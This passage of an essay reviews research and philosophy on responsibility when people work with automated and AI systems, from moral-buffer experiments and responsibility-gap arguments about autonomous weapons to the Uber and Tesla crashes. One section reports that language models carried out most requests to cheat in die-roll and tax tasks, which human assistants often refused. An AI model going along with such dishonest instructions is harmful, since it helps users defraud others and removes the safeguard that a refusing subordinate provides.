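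Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two did not differ significantly from those with six, so felt responsibility seems to drop when people lose their last choice rather than gradually as their options decrease. Participants with one action were also less inclined to say they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it, but they did not blame the AI's developer more than the others did. The abstract reports that ratings of the AI did not change either, but the detailed results show a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

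This is not clearly a moral buffer, because someone with only one available action actually has less control. These participants could reject the action, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions, and rejecting it would not have saved the drone. The air-defence operator has more control because her veto would stop the launch.

The participants who could choose between several actions misjudged their situation more. In the last video, none of their actions could have prevented the crash, but they felt responsible because they thought they had a real choice. A designer could exploit this by always giving operators a second option that never helps, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

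The group with one action also made the best decisions, while the groups with two or four actions did no better than the group with six. So the only restriction that made the drone safer also made its supervisors feel less responsible. The one-action group was almost certain to do best, because the AI made no mistakes until the last video and these participants only had to accept the action it left them. If an AI sometimes removed the right action, safety would depend on someone noticing, and a person who feels less responsible may be less likely to check.

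A person advised by a machine can still choose any option. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. They saw a radar grid showing allied positions and, in two-thirds of trials, an enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die, but attacking could kill allies who were too close. The cadets worked without help, with processed information about the enemy and the risk, or with a recommendation to attack or not. After each block of trials, they rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 (none) to 100 (full).

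The average rating was 84 without help, 72 with information and 59 with a recommendation. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but both were clearly lower than the first. The cadets could always decide for themselves, so loss of control does not explain the drop the way it does for the drone supervisors. The cadets' case is closer to what Cummings describes. A rating of 59 is still much nearer to "entirely responsible" than to "not responsible at all".

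Two features of the experiment make the result harder to interpret. Each cadet answered the same question after all three kinds of block, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The experiment also had no human adviser to compare with the machine. Advice from a fellow officer might reduce a cadet's sense of responsibility just as much, which would mean the effect comes from receiving advice rather than from the machine.

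### The sense of agency

People may not know how responsible they feel, or may give the answer that makes them look good, so some researchers measure the feeling indirectly, through the sense of agency, which is the feeling of causing something through one's own action. When a button press is followed by a tone, people tend to judge the delay as shorter if they pressed the button voluntarily than if they were passive. Psychologists call this intentional binding, and treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

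*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012) used this method in a flight simulation. With each increase in automation, participants' estimates of the delay grew, and their ratings of their own control changed with them. The Belgian cadets' estimates did not change with the level of assistance, although their ratings of responsibility fell. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the three levels may have been too similar to affect the indirect measure. Or the two measures may capture different things. A cadet who presses the attack button may be sure that he caused the attack but think that the machine shares responsibility for the decision.

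In the obedience study *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018), volunteers took turns as a commander, an agent and a victim who received painful shocks. Agents had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders than when they chose freely, and commanders' sense of agency was also reduced when they gave orders. If this happens in real chains of command, it may be that nobody involved fully feels the act was their own.

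In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), 48 people decided, 60 times in each condition, whether to order a mildly painful shock to another participant in return for a little money. In one condition a person carried out the order, and in another a simple mechanical device did. In a third, participants only passed on the experimenter's orders to a person.

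| Participant's role | Felt responsibility | Shocks ordered out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding a machine | 86% | 22.6 |
| Commanding a person | 76% | 22.5 |
| Passing on orders to a person | 56% | 27.5 |

People felt more responsible when they acted through a machine than through another person. One measure of brain activity in response to the victim's shocks was also higher, but two related measures and estimates of the delay did not clearly differ. The responsibility ratings fit the explanation suggested for the pasteurisation experiment, that people share responsibility with a human partner but not with a machine.

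This result does not necessarily conflict with the cadets'. The device in the shock experiment only pressed the button that its commander had chosen, while the cadets' system helped them choose. Someone who follows a recommendation can blame it for her choice, but someone whose device only carried out her order cannot blame the device for it. Cummings's claim that the machine joins the group that shares responsibility therefore looks more plausible for machines that recommend actions than for machines that only carry out orders. Neither experiment covers an autonomous weapon that both selects a target and fires.

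*Neural correlates of the sense of agency in free and coerced moral* (2025) found that people had a weaker sense of agency when they followed orders, and that the related brain activity did not differ between soldiers and civilians. However, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*, the study compared 19 officer cadets with 24 civilians, and a comparison that small could easily miss a moderate difference. These experiments therefore do not show whether military life changes the sense of agency.

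### Behaving worse

In the shock experiment, participants who reported feeling more responsible ordered fewer shocks, with a correlation of −0.39. This fits the idea that people who feel less responsible treat others worse. But participants rated their responsibility after ordering the shocks, and someone who has just hurt another person many times has a reason to play down their part in it. Participants also felt ten points more responsible when commanding a machine, yet they ordered almost the same number of shocks. If feeling responsible had restrained them, they should have ordered roughly three or four fewer.

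The amount of help the cadets received also made no significant difference to how often they attacked. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94% of the time without help and 96% with a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. As in Salatino's later experiment with shorter deadlines, the cadets felt less responsible but did not attack more. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army paper, also found that software for interpreting images had no significant effect on whether people chose to shoot in simple situations where they trusted their own eyes. A machine has little chance to change decisions in such situations, because the right answer is fairly clear without it.

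The evidence that machines worsen behaviour is stronger when people can profit by letting a machine cheat for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. Each report earned them between one cent for a one and six cents for a six. In the first experiment, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

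| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers attribute most of this pattern to deniability. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever she rolls a one has to spell out the lie. If she instead turns a dial towards profit, the machine works out how to cheat, and she can avoid thinking of herself as a cheat. Giving instructions this way closely resembles a moral buffer, though it doesn't depend on distance from a victim or advice from a computer.

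The figure for the dial exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the most accurate counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would count as honest about 14% of the time, close to the rate the researchers found. But their main conclusions held when they compared the reported rolls instead of classifying participants as honest or dishonest. Deniability does not explain why a quarter of participants cheated when they had to write out every rule, which the researchers had not expected.

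In a second experiment, 801 participants went through the same conditions, except that those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, whichever interface they had, and those who delegated cheated at much the same rates as in the first experiment. So the vaguer interfaces seem to have led people to cheat once they were using them, without attracting more people who wanted to cheat.

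When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both machines and human assistants, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between the two. In a further experiment, people reported their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference. So people behave worse when they can give vague instructions, but giving them to a machine instead of a person makes their behavior only slightly worse, if at all.

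Köbis and colleagues report a larger difference in how often the assistants complied. Human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so current rates may differ. The result suggests that a human subordinate's ability to refuse a wrongful order is a safeguard, which Cummings's argument leaves out. A machine that never refuses would remove that safeguard even if its user felt fully responsible.

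The experiment does not establish that people cheated because they felt less responsible. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* comes closer to linking responsibility with behavior. Participants decided how much money to give to someone else, and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave less, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. They may have involved it to shed responsibility, or for another reason and then used it as an excuse. People with stronger concern for others were also more likely to involve the AI, which makes sense if they would have felt worse about giving little on their own.

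Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* studied a game in which players contribute to a common fund and risk losing everything they keep if the fund falls short. People who delegated their moves to artificial agents acted more cooperatively, possibly because they had to choose a policy before another player's stinginess could provoke them to retaliate. In the die task, by contrast, delegating only made it easier to take money without admitting it. Whether delegation makes people more selfish therefore seems to depend on what it lets them avoid facing.

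### Being blamed by others

When Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, ticket prices at its main German competitor, Lufthansa, rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether individuals can hide behind algorithms.

In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or those of an agent would determine another participant's pay. The agent was another person for half of the participants and a machine for the rest. The researchers set the machine to perform exactly as well as the people in the room. Each participant then said how much they would add to or take from the decision-maker's earnings, up to €4, depending on whether the decision-maker had delegated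 and whether the result was a success or a failure.

After a failure, people in the machine group gave an average of €0.85 to someone who had used their own answers and €1.30 to someone who had delegated. In the human group the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame onto machines but not onto other people.

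The evidence for that contrast is weak. One difference was statistically significant and the other was not, but this does not show that the two differ from each other, and the paper reports no direct test. Based on its statistics, a contrast this large would arise by chance about one time in five. People in the machine group gave delegators 44 cents more after a failure, but they also gave about 32 cents more after a success. The difference after a success could be chance, but if both differences are real, participants may have approved of using the machine in general rather than excused its failures in particular.

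The experiment measured what others paid the decision-makers, not how guilty they felt, although the abstract says they rid themselves of "guilt". The decision-makers also do not seem to have expected to escape blame. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, an insignificant difference. People were more likely to delegate if they thought they had made more mistakes, which is a good reason to delegate.

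Other people can also blame a person more for using a machine. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, described a war crime to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. For some participants the pilot was an experienced human, and for others it was an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the causal and moral responsibility of the pilot and the general separately. This avoids some of the ambiguity of the single question in the drone supervisor study.

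Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but still rated its responsibility above the midpoint of the scale on average. In Japan, the average was not clearly above the midpoint. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. If one person read about the AI pilot and another about the human pilot, the first would give the general the higher rating roughly 68% of the time. The combined rating for the general and pilot hardly changed, so participants seem to have shifted some of the responsibility from the pilot to the general.

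Kneer and Christen nonetheless conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, which is the reverse of what they found for the general. Participants did blame the general who sent the AI less than they blamed a human pilot who dropped the bombs himself. If a state replaced its pilots with machines, the public might therefore blame its commanders more, but blame no individual as much as it would have blamed the pilot.

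The two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether delegating to a machine protects someone from blame, but the experiments make different comparisons. Feier and colleagues mainly compared delegating to a machine with doing the work oneself, while Kneer and Christen compared sending a machine with sending a person. The closest match to that second comparison in Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment is between people whose machine failed (€1.30) and people whose human agent failed (€0.83), and that difference could also be due to chance. The cases also differ morally. A human pilot who knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers is obviously to blame, so replacing him with a machine leaves much more blame to assign elsewhere than replacing someone who got a puzzle wrong.

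When a person shares control with a machine, the person may also make a mistake. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people put less of the blame on the machine.

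This matters for anyone who supervises a machine, because an accident usually happens when the machine does the wrong thing and the supervisor does not correct it. If people judge air-defence crews as they judge drivers, they will tend to blame the operator who let the battery fire more than the computer that misclassified the track. Blaming the machine less is reasonable in that a machine cannot deserve blame, but a public that overlooks its mistake may also overlook the mistakes of the people who built it, who can deserve blame.

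### How much of the argument these experiments support

The best-supported claim in Cummings's argument is that automated advice can make people feel less responsible for a decision that remains theirs. The evidence comes mainly from two small groups of military trainees and officers in Brussels. People also readily attribute responsibility to machines, which supports her premise that users ascribe agency to them. But the participants who judged the AI pilot were onlookers with no wrongdoing of their own to excuse, and they held the general more responsible, so treating a machine as an agent does not automatically reduce the responsibility assigned to the nearest human.

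There is much less evidence that weaker feelings lead to worse conduct. In the military experiments, participants' feelings changed but their attacks did not. The die experiments found a change in honesty, with no clear change in moral emotions. Cummings's conclusion could still hold because it concerns only what users feel, but her practical worry could not, because a buffer that never changed users' decisions would matter little to the people those decisions affect.

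These experiments have hardly tested the effect of distance. The shock experimenters did compare brain scans of people who ordered shocks with scans from an earlier experiment in which people delivered them directly. In those who only gave orders, some areas linked with empathy responded less to the victim's pain. However, Caspar and colleagues caution against inferring mental states from such differences, and the people who gave orders were no more willing to have someone shocked than those who pressed the button.

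The stakes were also very low. Someone who always reported a six in the die task would earn 60 cents, about 25 cents more than an honest participant could expect. The drone crashes appeared only in videos, and no one died in the radar task. People might take more care when a real patient could die, and resist the machine's influence. Or they might want an excuse much more after a real death than after an imaginary one. Experiments with harmless outcomes cannot show which effect is stronger.

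Most participants were also students or people recruited online. The cadets had learned some of the law of armed conflict but had not spent years using a system. A qualified operator may have a firmer sense of what her job requires. She may also have seen colleagues punished for a machine's mistake, which could make her feel more answerable for following its advice or more anxious about overriding it.

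Few of these experiments lasted longer than an afternoon, but *Robots in the moral loop* followed 62 military cadets through three months of a course, in which they worked with either a human or a robot assistant that performed the same tasks. It includes the human comparison missing from the radar experiment, but three months of coursework is still very different from a career. If moral buffers form gradually, as in Cummings's hospital example, an experiment that measures people's responses an hour after they first encounter a machine would miss most of the effect.

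## Who is to blame when many people and a machine contribute

A cadet can feel responsible for a harm that was not her fault, and the public can blame the wrong person, so working out who deserves blame is a separate task. This was hard in large organisations long before machines could learn.

### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the common approaches of holding the person at the top responsible for everything or holding the organisation responsible as a whole. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and whether she has an excuse.

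This approach can hold individuals responsible more often than one might expect. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) discusses the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Perhaps no individual caused all the damage to the Gulf of Mexico, but some individual may have caused the failure to take a usual safety precaution. An executive is not always excused by the fact that she could not have known which crew would skip which step, since some faults are so common that any competent executive should expect and guard against them.

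Even so, he thinks that after everyone has received their share of blame, the harm still seems greater than all their faults put together. But this does not show that someone has escaped blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity that has to add up to the size of the harm. Two people who push a man off a bridge together are each fully to blame for his death. Ten people whose small oversights combine to sink a ship may each deserve only mild blame, even if many passengers drown.

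When several people are responsible for an accident, it can be hard to work out how responsible each of them is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) describes one such case, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian coast in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody checked them, and the designers had fitted no lights to warn the captain.

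Computers add further obstacles. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. Suppose a hospital program fails to warn a nurse about a dying patient. Engineers, data suppliers and hospital managers all contributed, so it is unclear whose mistake caused the failure (many hands). The company calls the failure a bug, as if nobody could have avoided it. The nurse blames the computer, making it a scapegoat. Under the licence, the company owns the software but is not liable if it fails.

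These barriers can all hide people who deserve blame. With machines that learn, some philosophers think there may be nobody to find.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with ordinary machines. The manufacturer describes in a manual how a machine will behave, and so passes control of it to the operator. She is then responsible for what she does with the machine, unless it fails to behave as described, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

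A machine that keeps learning while people use it does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult the crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. The vehicle drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on data it had gathered on Mars. Errors are also unavoidable in a machine that learns by trial and error, because it has to try things that may not work. Matthias thinks that people often cannot supervise such machines, because the machines may be too fast or have more information than their supervisors, and that society will not give them up.

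Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. In the paper's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try when there is no pilot.

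Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. The designers of a learning machine cannot control or foresee some of the things it does.
3. The people who use or command it cannot do so either.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame or be a fit object of punishment.
5. There is nobody else to blame.
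6. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them because they make their own decisions in battle, but who are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

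He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time raised no new problem, because they were like other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. His argument is about machines that choose their own targets for reasons of their own. But he thinks a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. If a pilot fires because software has labelled an aircraft as hostile, it matters who was responsible for the label. The air-defence operator with her ten-second veto is in the same position as the pilot.

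The premise that machines cannot be morally responsible is fairly secure for now. Sparrow argues that punishment has to make its object suffer, in a way that we would regret if we learned that we had punished the wrong one. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but neither would count as punishment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* leaves more room for the premise to change. It imagines a scientist who replaces a person's nerve cells with microchips one at a time, without altering what the cells do, and asks whether it is still nonsense to think that a machine could feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible, since dogs feel pain and we do not hold them morally responsible for knocking over a vase.

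Daniel Tigard argues instead in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, which can adapt to include new kinds of machine. We can correct a machine, restrict it or switch it off, as we do with a faulty boiler, but this would not give the families of the dead soldiers the remorse or the explanation that they could demand from a pilot.

### Blame for taking the risk

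The premises about designers and commanders are weaker because they depend on how much a person must foresee to be blamed. A commander may know that aircraft of this type sometimes attack people they should spare, even if she cannot know that hers will bomb these particular soldiers. Similarly, we blame a drunk driver for hitting someone even though he did not know whom he would hit.

Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but someone deciding whether to install a lift needs to know how often and how badly it fails, rather than a guarantee that it won't. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers.

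People further up the chain can often foresee more. Suppose that the aircraft wrongly attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in 1,000, and that its missions are independent. An officer who orders a single mission can reasonably expect this not to happen. But a defence ministry that plans 5,000 missions faces a chance of at least one such attack of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The ministry can be almost certain that its aircraft will commit an atrocity, although nobody can say when. It also has control, because it can decide not to buy the aircraft.

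Whether the ministry deserves blame then depends on whether it was right to take the risk. If human pilots would attack surrendering soldiers on one mission in 10,000, the ministry has raised the expected number of attacks from 0.5 to five and would need an extraordinary justification. If they would do so on two missions in 1,000, it has cut the expected number from ten to five. If it also took reasonable steps to make the aircraft safer, it is hard to say what the ministry did wrong in that second case.

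Sparrow anticipates this objection. He says it treats "smart" weapons like artillery, whose users accept that some shells will land in the wrong place. He finds this odd, because the attraction of autonomous weapons is that they are supposed to choose targets well. If the machine really chooses, he thinks it is unfair to hold the commander responsible for a choice she did not control.

But we can blame her for her own choice instead. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground does not control which child it bites, but still deserves blame for letting it loose. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects the argument altogether and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle.

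The reply is stronger when the risk was justified. A human pilot who bombed the soldiers would be a murderer. A commander who took an unjustified risk is reckless, which is usually less bad, and one who took a justified risk is not to blame at all. So some deaths can look like murder even though nobody deserves blame for them. These cases are much rarer than the original argument implies, since they require everyone involved to have acted well. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs similarly complains that people who worry about responsibility gaps have not made clear when they occur.

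### Commanders and institutions

Military ethics already has a way to blame people for killings they did not carry out. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* uses the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who, with several others, planned the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl. Green also killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had needed a waiver to enlist because of his criminal record. Before the murders, he told a combat stress team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he wrote "None other than killing Iraqis" on a form that asked about his interests, but his superiors left him on duty.

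Green's guilt did not reduce theirs. They deserved blame for keeping an armed man in a job he was plainly unfit to do. Schieman argues that a commander has the same duty towards autonomous weapons, which he regards as sophisticated tools. If she sends out a machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians, she shares responsibility for the result and can be at fault through incompetence as well as malice.

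The comparison works best when there were warnings. A commander whose weapon had passed every test is more like an officer whose exemplary soldier suddenly murders someone. We would not normally blame that officer, but we could still blame the soldier, and there is no such person to blame when the killer is a machine.

Johannes Himmelreich thinks commanders have more control than this suggests. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), he rejects the assumption that they have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and argues that they can be responsible for that harm because they are in command. This seems right about a commander who can keep the weapon away from places where it is likely to fail. She has less control if it fails in conditions that looked safe.

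Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claims that autonomous weapons make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. They might do so by recording the orders they receive, whereas a soldier could lie about the orders he or she was given. But a record only helps if investigators can get and understand it.

The premise that there is nobody else to blame also leaves out institutions. Suppose a board of three officials is deciding whether to buy a weapon. They vote separately on whether it is accurate enough, whether its crews have had enough training, and whether operators can stop it in time. Their rules require them to buy it if a majority votes yes on each question. Each official votes no on a different question, so every question passes by two votes to one, and the board buys a weapon that all three members think it should reject. The philosopher Philip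 Pettit calls this kind of result a discursive dilemma.

A board can answer for its decision in ways that a machine cannot, by explaining itself, apologising, compensating the victims and changing its rules. But Thompson warns against blaming only the organisation. Individual members suffer when an organisation is punished, and if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused. In the example, someone wrote the voting rule, and each official could see where it was leading and could have objected. If they did object and had no power to stop the purchase, there may be no one to blame but the board.

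### Would a gap matter?

Suppose now that everyone acted well, the aircraft bombed the soldiers anyway, and nobody deserves blame. Someone can still take responsibility for what happened. A government can compensate the families and withdraw the aircraft without having been at fault, just as a careful manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product. An officer could also agree in advance to answer for whatever the aircraft does. It would then be fair to demand an explanation from her, and perhaps her resignation, but not to imprison her for murder, because her agreement would not make her guilty of it.

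John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that compensation is often not enough for people who have suffered a serious wrong, because they also want to see someone punished who deserves it. If robots do more of the harm, there will more often be no such person. Danaher calls this mismatch a retribution gap and thinks it will be harder to close than gaps in liability. He expects that people may look for scapegoats or lose confidence in the law, but he also sees an opportunity for those who want to abandon retribution.

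Danaher's prediction does not depend on the desire for punishment being reasonable. Even if people should give up that desire when nobody did wrong, as they do after an earthquake, an innocent operator may go to prison if relatives and newspapers demand a culprit.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* and Königs both argue that a responsibility gap would not necessarily be a problem even if it existed. Sparrow gives two main reasons why it would be: we could not prosecute war crimes, so armies would behave worse, and we would show no respect for the people we killed. The worry about prosecution is limited if we can still punish commanders and manufacturers for carelessness, since they would still have a reason to take care. As for respect, suppose machines would commit five atrocities where human pilots would commit ten. Insisting on human pilots so that there is always a culprit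 would mean five more atrocities, and it is hard to see how that respects the victims.

A better practical reason to worry is that an army or a company can claim that nobody was at fault when somebody was. Outsiders will often struggle to prove otherwise, and in the example the ministry itself will have produced the figures that show its machines are safer than pilots. The more readily people accept that learning machines do unforeseeable things, the easier it becomes to pass off carelessness as bad luck. These false claims let guilty people escape, even though a genuine gap in responsibility may do little harm.

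### The moral crumple zone

Even when the people at the top escape blame, someone lower down may not. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame for a system they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

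She gives the example of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

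In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots pulled the nose up, stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. At one point the wings met the air at such a steep angle that the computer rejected the reading and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up, and they were already being replaced on other aircraft of the same model. Elish found that American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. A typical report, from CNN, mentioned the blocked sensors but explained only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the problem.

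Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly in the first days after a dramatic accident, when people know little except who was at the controls.

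She chose these cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how common moral crumple zones are. They also do not show that the operators were blameless. The Air France pilots had enough height and, at first, enough time to recover from the stall. A person can deserve some blame and still be a moral crumple zone if they also take other people's share. To tell whether that has happened, we need to know what that person could have done and what everyone else did.

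In experiments, people who read about crashes tend to blame a human driver more than an automated car when both make mistakes, which suggests the pattern may extend beyond these cases. Courts have now dealt with such crashes too, and have divided the blame in very different ways.

### Two fatal crashes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as a safety driver, paid to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports that an interior camera showed her looking down for an extended period.

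The car was also badly prepared for someone crossing there. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's software failed to identify Herzberg as a person crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had not designed the brakes to prevent an imminent crash. According to KQED's *Safety Agency*, the system determined about 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed, but the car did not slow down. METRO Magazine reports that the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

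The police chief in Tempe soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges. Federal investigators found fault with both. Laing, reporting for *The Detroit News*, quotes their finding that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. They also found that three shortcomings at Uber had contributed, one of which was that the company did too little to address complacency among its safety drivers. Complacency is a well-known result of asking people to watch a machine that usually works.

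Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

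The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. If she had been waiting for the car to notice the danger, the answer would be no, since 1.3 seconds is barely enough time to react. But her job was to watch the road herself, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She therefore bore some of the blame, but she was also a moral crumple zone in the sense that she alone was convicted of a crime over a death to which her employer's decisions had also contributed.

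The other crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's speed control. The lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

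In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the compensation for both victims at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla's total was about $243 million. That was almost twice the full compensation, although the jury thought Tesla was responsible for only a third of the harm. Anyone who saw only the total might have thought the jury mostly blamed the company. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant at the trial, so the verdict did not require him to pay the other two-thirds of the compensation.

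Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but a higher court can still change the result.

A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty, while a civil jury in Florida can divide fault into percentages. These two cases therefore do not show that American law moved from blaming drivers to blaming companies. No jury divided fault for the Tempe crash, because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty. If one had, it might have given Uber a substantial share.

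The drivers also had different roles. Vasquez's employer paid her to supervise an experimental car, so she had a clear duty not to rely on it. McGee was a customer. He also had a duty to watch the road, but he said he had expected the car to warn him and brake. If Tesla's marketing encouraged that belief, the company helped cause his overtrust. A jury that assigns two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to the manufacturer treats overtrust as a fault that someone else can help cause.

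Percentages also have limits, because they have to add up to 100 for a court to divide a sum of money, and moral blame has no fixed total. McGee would have been just as careless if Tesla had behaved worse. But a court that considers the driver and the manufacturer together is less likely to overlook either than one that tries the driver alone.

### Four ways for blame to go wrong

Blame can fail in at least four ways, and a single accident may involve more than one of them.

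| What goes wrong | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody deserves blame | Everyone took justified risks and reasonable care, but the machine did something terrible | Sparrow's surrendering soldiers, if the aircraft was safer than human pilots and nobody was careless |
| Many people deserve blame, but each feels little | Each person sees only a small contribution, and a moral buffer may make it seem smaller | A hospital program that fails after mistakes by its engineers, data suppliers and managers |
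| The wrong person gets the blame | The operator is visible and the decisions that limited her control are not | The operators at Three Mile Island, to the extent that they took the blame for the control room's design |
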